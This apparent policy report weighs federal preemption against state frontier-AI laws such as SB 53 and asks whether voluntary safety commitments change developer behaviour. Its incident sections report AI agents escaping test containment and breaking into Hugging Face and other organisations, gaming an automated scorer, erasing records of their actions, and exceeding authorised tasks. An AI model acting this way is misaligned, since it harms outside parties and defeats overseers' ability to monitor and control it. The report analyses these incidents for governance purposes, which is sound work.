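In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but would still do more harm than good. The argument is unusual because Bullock accepts most of what the draft's defenders believe.

Bullock praises the June draft because a federal agency could add detailed rules that a state would struggle to write, though much of the draft's transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53. Under Illinois's law, for example, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and show competence, but no agency has explicit power to define these requirements, and AI companies pay the auditors they hire. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the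 June draft, CAISI would have set conflict-of-interest rules for auditors and revoked the licenses of bad ones.

Federal rules could also have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. In California, a developer can comply with a framework that covers every required subject in vague terms.

In exchange, the draft's preemption clause would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that appears in no existing preemption statute. Bullock predicts that judges would look at what a state law does, whatever its drafters call it. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where it held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the ban did this in effect, even though it was written as a sales rule.

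The same reasoning could apply to many AI laws. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. As written, the law regulates what companies offer to the public, which the draft would have let states do. But if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a judge might treat the law as a rule about development. Bullock thinks the clause might have displaced child-safety laws of this kind, such as Idaho's, and would almost certainly have displaced the Texas and Colorado AI laws. The draft had no comparable federal protection for children, so it would have given up popular child-safety laws in exchange for frontier rules on a different subject.

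Bullock worries more about the draft's effect on future state laws than on existing ones. As models become more dangerous, states will probably pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. The draft would have blocked them, and Bullock fears it might have locked in an inadequate framework indefinitely, because Congress rarely passes AI laws.

The draft's three-year limit weakens that last point, since states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted. But Congress sometimes renews expiring laws, and the same draft would have renewed a 2015 cybersecurity law. If Congress had liked the federal duties, it would have had good reason to extend the ban along with them.

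One can doubt that states are able to run a complex system and still value the laws they might pass next, though the two views are in some tension. A state doesn't need much expertise to require a document or a deadline, and California's law gave Congress a text to copy.

Bullock argues that Congress should not wait to pass a statute, because without one, security agencies will handle dangerous models case by case, as they did with Anthropic in June. He would accept preemption of state rules on transparency, audits and incidents if strong federal rules on the same subjects replaced them. He thinks most AI safety advocates would drop their opposition to preemption on those terms.

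The July bill came close to offering it, and Bullock's opinion changed. In comments that Trahan's office published, he calls the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but adds that it still has flaws and looks hard to pass. The office was collecting praise for the bill, so his short statement is a poor guide to what he would still change.

The July ban is much narrower than June's, but it is permanent, which is still a problem by his own argument. If the federal reporting rules look too weak in 2030, a state couldn't add to them and would have to persuade Congress to amend a law that took years to pass.

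### The case for one national rule

Defenders of preemption argue that a single federal rule would be clearer, cheaper and better enforced. Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for focusing on a handful of companies "through a coherent federal standard" and leaving everyone else alone.

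The gain in clarity would be modest for the three existing laws. A developer can adopt the 72-hour deadline everywhere and publish much the same framework for all three states. Some events may count as incidents in one state but not another, but a cautious company can report them in both.

The cost argument is also weak for short reports. Sending the same three pages to three offices would cost very little for a company with billions of dollars to spend on AI. But if ten states each required a separate audit with its own standards, engineers would spend weeks answering similar questions, and more people would handle the company's most sensitive records. So the patchwork argument is more persuasive against laws that states may pass than against those they have passed. California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which stops the state's cities and counties from making their own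 rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks.

Enforcement is the best reason for a national rule. The federal government has experienced rule-writers and classified knowledge of weapons, and it doesn't face the constitutional limits on one state regulating companies in another. But it must also be willing to enforce the rule. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, and Lutnick's department would run the system. A person the Washington Examiner interviewed about the June draft said that without federal workers to pursue it, "it's just words on paper". The July bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue under it too.

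A federal floor could provide some of the same convenience. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to recognize a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the recognized rule then counts as complying with California's, so the company with the deceptive model could file one report. But California would have to agree, the arrangement covers only incident reports, and it wouldn't stop another state from requiring an audit later.

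The choice between preemption and a federal floor affects whether a bill can win enough votes. Trump has declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026). Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in exchange for binding federal duties. A floor would keep those duties but give up most of the preemption, which was the main thing Obernolte's side got from the bargain.

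## Do voluntary promises and disclosure rules change what developers do?

Preempting state disclosure duties would do little harm if those duties did not change how companies behave. Some evidence on this now comes from more than three years of voluntary promises, eleven months under California's SB 53, and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into other organizations' computers.

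There are three separate questions: whether companies publish what they promised, whether it is accurate, and whether publishing it reduces risk. A company could publish every document on time and still mislead its readers, or honestly describe safeguards that are poor.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies against a rubric, using public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

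Such a wide gap suggests that signing the commitments alone did little to determine what a company did. But a company that protected its model weights well and kept quiet about it would have scored badly, so the scores are a better measure of openness than of safety. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and their wording was often too vague to show what they required. The scores are now mostly of historical interest, since they date from before the models of 2026 and before SB 53 took effect.

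At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, still hadn't published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

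Twelve of the 20 companies (60 percent) published their frameworks, which was one of the easiest promises to keep. Still, those twelve did so before SB 53 took effect, which is decent evidence that voluntary commitments can get companies to produce documents.

The promise to withhold a dangerous model matters much more, and outsiders can check whether a company keeps it only if the company sets a precise threshold and discloses its test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible for that work.

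The scores were low. The researchers say this may be natural in a young field, but they also found the commitments too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or check later whether it had kept its word. However, they graded only documents, so a careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless company whose framework was well written.

### The first eleven months of SB 53

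SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks legally binding. The first prominent accusation of a violation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

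OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify, in the safety report released with the model, when the extra safeguards were needed. There appears to be no public ruling on who was right.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model, so disclosure worked here much as its advocates hope. But the framework's vague wording also gave OpenAI its defense. If a company can interpret its framework in a new model's report, it can choose the reading that lets the release go ahead.

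Nobody routinely checks whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state attorney general. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, so tips may be scarce.

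Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain. No fine under SB 53 appears to be public so far.

There is even less public evidence on incident reports. Developers file them confidentially through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports are exempt from public-records requests, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. Outsiders therefore don't know how many reports, if any, California has received.

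At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the local news site Mission Local. She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. A lack of incident reports would therefore be equally consistent with full compliance and with no compliance.

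The law looks better when judged by the evidence it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before writing stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify their claims. The incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 were an early test of whether that evidence reaches the state.

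### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, when the models escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. An internal research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, contributed. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
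|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | AI agents in training start leaving each other messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, which noticed some of this around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Agents in a hacking test take control of the service | On-call staff, who looked into an alert and let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | The service has crashed; OpenAI finds the intrusion and takes the service offline | Incident responders; OpenAI also tells the service's maker about the flaw |
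| July 8–13 | A day after testing resumes, agents reach the internet again, and they go on to break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but apparently not OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI accepts responsibility | The public |
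| August 5–26 | OpenAI describes the earlier warning signs at a conference and then in its report | The public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED. Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company's July 16 announcement described an AI agent running on a model Hugging Face couldn't identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

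OpenAI staff had therefore seen signs of trouble eight weeks before the public learned of the company's role. OpenAI admits that some of those signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered. Much of the information was inside the company but hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it. A duty to report to the government helps in such a case only if somebody inside the company first recognizes that the event is serious.

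### How outsiders corrected the account

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. According to METR (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

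People had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but the investigation found that about 700 had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. State attorneys general had written in an August 4 letter to OpenAI that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), but the investigators said the agents could already produce the answers.

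If the agents had only sought the answers, a developer could prevent a repeat largely by keeping answers out of reach. Agents that try to hide how they got an answer should worry a regulator more, because developers rely on the same kind of records to notice misbehavior.

The investigation had large gaps. It covered only June 26 to July 13, so it missed the events of May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its managers did, although the account of the agents' actions has been reasonably well checked.

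Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help show whether the test had pushed the models toward this behavior. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI to another incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

### Which legal duties applied

No federal law required OpenAI to report the incident, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. SB 53 was, but only its deception category applies without actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the case against that category's three conditions:

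- The model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit the deception. The condition was arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking and not deception.
- The episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

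They concluded that the duty arguably didn't apply. At the August 10 hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services agreed that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

OpenAI's technical report, published 16 days later, strengthens the case that the deception condition was met. The company says the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions, and were open about this in their written reasoning. It is still doubtful that the catastrophic risk condition was met, but hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company, with some of them hiding what they did, is at least some evidence of such a risk.

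If the law had applied, the deadline for OpenAI's report would have depended on which event started the count. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company's public disclosure. Counting from the June 27 alert, it would have been due on July 12, during the break-in. If the June event counted as a loss of control, the 72-hour limit in the proposed FRONTIER Act would have required a report on that alert by June 30, eight days before the agents reached the internet again.

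A short report might not have led anybody in government to act. But a duty to report can also change what a company does internally, because somebody has to decide whether an event is reportable. In June, the on-call staff might have taken that question to more senior people. This is speculation, but it fits what OpenAI says went wrong.

One SB 53 duty clearly did apply that summer. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries are confidential, so the public doesn't know what OpenAI told California about its research models. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report on risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, companies have a reason to do fewer assessments or do them less carefully.

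Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Bonta has since announced an investigation and that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena. A subpoena can cover the internal decisions that the invited researchers agreed not to examine.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began looking for similar problems two days after OpenAI's announcement. It first reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a later assessment added a fourth. In all four, Claude models were doing hacking exercises that Anthropic believed had no internet access. The test environment was misconfigured, and the models attacked real organizations.

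- January 2026: An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems. Nobody at Anthropic notices.
- April: The earliest of the other three incidents takes place.
- July 23: Anthropic begins reviewing its records and stops all its hacking tests the same day.
- July 24: It has identified three incidents.
- July 27: It notifies its testing partner and the three affected organizations, although it can't reach one of them. The two it reaches had not detected the attacks.
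- July 30: It tells the public.
- August: While collecting records for METR, it finds a set that its review had missed, and in it the January incident.
- September 9: It discloses that incident, as KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. Anthropic presented its July account as a voluntary disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says its own Claude models breached three companies during cyber tests*.

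Anthropic gave its account promptly once it had started looking, but its interpretation turned out to be too favorable. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took that as evidence that they believed it was one.

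Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its later assessment. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and that it was rushing to disclose.

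Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone in July, yet with full access to its own records it still missed one incident in four and misjudged the cause of the others. Because honest reports can be wrong, a law with a short deadline should probably require a follow-up report. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation that lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. That is much wider access than OpenAI gave.

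A government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also disclosed an incident from its own testing. It reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing by then.

### When OpenAI stopped on its own

The best evidence for voluntary restraint is Sabin's report that by late August OpenAI had paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra.

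On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

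These decisions were expensive, and no official is known to have ordered them, which suggests that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. OpenAI's conduct had also changed a great deal since June, when on-call staff let a test continue after agents had taken over an internal service.

The pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI had the problem under control. It followed another containment failure, two months after the company had begun tightening its security. OpenAI also wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders hear about the models a company holds back but not about those it releases after a close call, so a few well-known cases of restraint can't show how often a company chooses caution.

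It is also doubtful how voluntary these decisions were. By September, OpenAI faced investigations in at least two states, senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could restrict a model within days. SB 53 was also in force, so releasing the model might have been illegal in California if the standards Jain referred to are part of OpenAI's published framework. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a clear violation would have given Bonta a strong case when OpenAI was already under scrutiny.

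The same difficulty affects every decision a large American developer has made since January 1, 2026. Defenders of light-touch plans can point to real restraint, but developers showed it while a state safety law applied and stricter ones were on the way. Nobody knows how much of that restraint would last if Congress removed the state duties without replacing them.

### Does publication reduce risk?

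The company that scored highest on the White House commitments in 2025 had the most serious known incident of 2026, so a good disclosure score is a poor guide to whether a company can contain its models. This doesn't mean that openness is useless, since an open company's failures are also easier to learn about.

The number of incidents a company discloses is no better as a measure, because it depends on how hard the company looks. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million records to check for further cases. A developer that scanned none would have nothing to report and would look safer. Arnold and Llerena make the related point that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A mandatory disclosure rule would reduce that disadvantage, provided it also required companies to monitor their models.

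In one fairly clear case, publication reduced risk. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement. Within two days it had stopped its hacking tests, and within a week it had warned two organizations that didn't know they had been attacked. Because Anthropic states the reason for its review, this is better evidence than timing alone. Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

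OpenAI's announcement was voluntary, which supports the case for light-touch rules. It was also public. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to California, Anthropic might have learned nothing from it until an anonymized summary appeared in 2027. An incident-reporting law would do more to prevent repeat incidents if officials could quickly warn other developers.

It is harder to show that publication has made the models themselves safer. In an Anthropic simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. But Anthropic tentatively credits this large improvement to changes in training, and biased reasoning had generally been declining across its models. The newer models also took the harmful action only after stating that they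 were in a simulation, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

The evidence of reduced risk is weaker still for safety frameworks and transparency reports. SB 53 applies to all the leading American developers at once, so there is no similar group not covered by the law to compare them with. Comparing 2025 with 2026 doesn't help much because the models became far better at hacking in the meantime, and a resulting rise in incidents could easily hide a real benefit from the law.

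Disclosure has had a more visible effect on lawmakers. OpenAI, which opposed California's stricter 2024 bill, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The recommendations are due by November 16 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the FRONTIER Act became law in its July form, California could no longer adopt the recommendations on verification, auditors or incident reporting.

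## How have safety researchers and advocates judged the reliance on voluntary measures?

Most of the safety researchers and advocates who have taken a public position think voluntary measures help but are not enough. They disagree about what Congress should do instead, especially about whether a modest federal law would lead to a stronger one or hinder it. Several defenders of light-touch rules now support mandatory transparency for frontier developers.

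### The September letter to the Senate

On September 16, 2026, eight weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Senators were then discussing a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The signatories set three minimum conditions for any federal law:

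- The government, and not the companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models and of AI development must be mandatory.
- Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add their own rules.

The broad coalition of signatories includes groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. The five individual signatories included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

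None of the main federal texts meets all three conditions.

| Text | Binding standards set by government? | Mandatory independent evaluation? | May states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Policy Framework (March) | No | No | Not on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Partly: an official sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but developers choose their own risk thresholds | Yes for large developers, but not before release | Not on disclosure, audits or incident reports |
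| White House accord (September) | No | No; companies promise to hire an auditor | Yes; it doesn't affect state law |

The signatories write that companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. OpenAI's conduct supports the complaint about openness, since its staff saw warning signs eight weeks before the public learned of the company's role. But the signatories go too far in claiming that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do, because outside researchers had already published their investigation of OpenAI's agents.

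The summer's incidents also support testing before deployment less than they seem to. A rule that only required a test before deployment would not have stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test. A rule on how companies must contain models during testing might have. The demand for evaluation of "AI development" could include such a rule, though the letter doesn't specify this. The letter also contains no argument that the government would write better standards than the companies, which is the point most defenders of voluntary measures dispute.

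### Objections to the White House's approach

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticized the National Policy Framework the day it came out. In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), EPIC president Alan Butler calls the plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". EPIC found the recommendations vague and noted that they included no general privacy protections. It also thought the section on children did more to spare companies "excessive litigation" than to give them duties.

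EPIC lists no specific harms involving weapons or loss of control. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers those risks and reaches a similar verdict. It welcomes the Framework's protections for free speech but rejects even a strong version of the plan, because the plan overrides state laws "in the most important places" and replaces them with essentially nothing, not even a transparency requirement.

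Privacy and consumer groups agreed with catastrophic-risk groups about the Framework but wanted different things from Congress. In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed new federal duties on catastrophic risk, but mainly proposed leaving state law alone on privacy and consumer protection.

The White House accord of September 29 relies on voluntary action more openly than any other federal measure. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Trump added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused the models.

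Complexity is a good reason to send experts, but it doesn't mean outsiders can't do the job. The researchers who visited OpenAI showed that the attack was far larger than people had believed. Law enforcement, like the courts, mostly acts after the harm is done.

In the Brookings Institution article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that decides which controls its auditor examines can pass the audit and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

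The libertarian Cato Institute was more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Even Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start and not "the only thing we will ever do".

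### What the critics want instead

Some researchers and advocates would accept mandatory disclosure and audits now and improve them later. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI calls the bill "very much a step in the right direction" but sees important issues left to fix. In the same release, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks it is "actually worth going for" because outside evaluation would quickly build expertise, so the government would no longer depend on rushed efforts inside the executive branch. Leicht adds that evaluation would show officials how companies use their models internally.

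A sponsor's office chose these statements, so they are poor evidence of how common the view is. But several people in this group asked for changes even while praising the bill, so the statements are more useful for identifying what the group thinks is still missing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants more than disclosure. It says that the top three developers have all abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises in the last two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), has binding federal standards as its "keystone". The government would develop these standards with industry, starting from the best current practice, and revise them in cycles. ARI would accept narrow preemption, but only if the federal law met all of ARI's minimum conditions.

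One of those conditions, that a model must pass an evaluation before it reaches the public, is close to a license, even if Congress does not call it one. Licensing has had some unlikely supporters. According to the Institute for Law & AI, senior Trump administration officials spoke of mandatory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. In October, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

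Other advocates want to slow or stop AI development. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. MIRI has long called for an international halt. Advocates of this view think that nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable model, and that an honest transparency report wouldn't change that. But they don't necessarily oppose smaller measures, since MIRI's Bourgon signed the September letter.

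A larger group, at least by number of organizations, would keep state law until Congress offers something better. In June, more than 130 organizations asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act draft. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), grants that the draft's transparency duties are worthwhile, but calls preemption "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping". They argue that Congress could pass the good parts separately. They want "a strong federal floor" that states can build on, according to an excerpt in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026).

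Some of the opposition misjudged the industry's view. J.B. Branch called the draft a disaster "that Big Tech is celebrating" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). NetChoice, the industry's trade group, supported the effort in general but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk.

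### Public Knowledge's change of position

Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, another release from Trahan's office, gives the fullest account of the change, though Trahan is a sponsor and gained by it. In June the group warned that the draft's preemption would stop states from passing even light-touch rules on AI transparency and evaluation, and it offered to work with the sponsors. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects the bill covers, leaving states free to act on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases.

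The group remained uncomfortable with voluntary measures. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, wrote in the endorsement that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails", and that these rules should apply during a model's development, before deployment and after it.

Trahan's office says the rewrite addressed Public Knowledge's central concern. It did for most AI laws but only partly for frontier safety, because the July bill would still stop states from adding their own disclosure and audit duties. Public Knowledge also signed the September letter in support of a federal floor. The two positions are compatible if Public Knowledge endorsed the bill as the best one available, as "so far" suggests. Trahan's November revision would let states go further, which moves the bill toward what the group asked for in September.

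### The case for a light touch

*White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the free-market think tank R Street, makes a general case for a "try-first" policy, under which companies can build and release products without first meeting new AI rules, and existing regulators deal with problems in their own fields. It contrasts this with a European "regulate-first" approach. In 2025 testimony to a House committee, Thierer of R Street cited estimates of what state AI laws would cost and an essay blaming precautionary rules for Europe's lack of new technology companies.

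There is a good argument for this. The harm from a bad rule is hard to see, because nobody can point to the medicine or security tool that a company decided not to build. AI policy also goes out of date quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the recommendations of a House AI task force, which had finished its report less than two years earlier, had been "rendered obsolete", according to Duball.

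The difficulty of measuring AI strengthens the argument against fixed rules for frontier models. In statements that Lori Trahan's office collected, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says that AI is hard to measure and that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues there that independent verifiers can adapt "in a way static rules never could". If the law required a particular test for dangerous biology skills, developers might still be running it years after researchers had found a better one.

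But the same weakness in measurement is also an argument against voluntary testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, criticizes the country's reliance "almost entirely" on what developers choose to disclose and argues that licensed verifiers should fill the gap. Fathom developed that idea, so it has an interest in Congress adopting it. Still, poor measurement is mostly a reason to leave test methods out of the statute, and a much weaker reason to let companies keep their results private.

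Defenders also worry about the cost to smaller firms. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) argues that state rules would add compliance costs that could hold back development and competition. Fixed costs do take up a larger share of a small company's spending. Suppose complying with a safety law costs any developer $5 million a year. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so it would pay 1.5% of that, while a company at the bottom of the top tier would pay 0.15%. The difference is large, but 1.5% is unlikely to decide whether a company can compete, and most start-ups never train a frontier model.

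A related fear is that the largest companies would help write the rules and use them to keep rivals out. This could happen with a licensing system, but it can also happen without any law. In August, the White House settled its testing arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies but declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy. A published rule would at least let a small company see what it had to do and challenge the rule in court.

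R Street describes an "AI Cold War" and warns that heavy regulation would give China the lead. Branch (2025), testifying to the House for Public Citizen, called it a "false premise" that regulation and competitiveness exclude each other. The effect on competitiveness depends largely on the particular duty. A government approval process that delayed each new model by three months could erase much of American developers' lead, while a transparency report due on release day or a one-page incident report would barely affect it.

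### Defenders who accept mandatory transparency

Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, has warned for years about states overregulating AI. *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes federal preemption. Yet his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combines transparency duties for frontier systems with a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary laws. The National Policy Framework kept the idea of preemption but left out the transparency duties.

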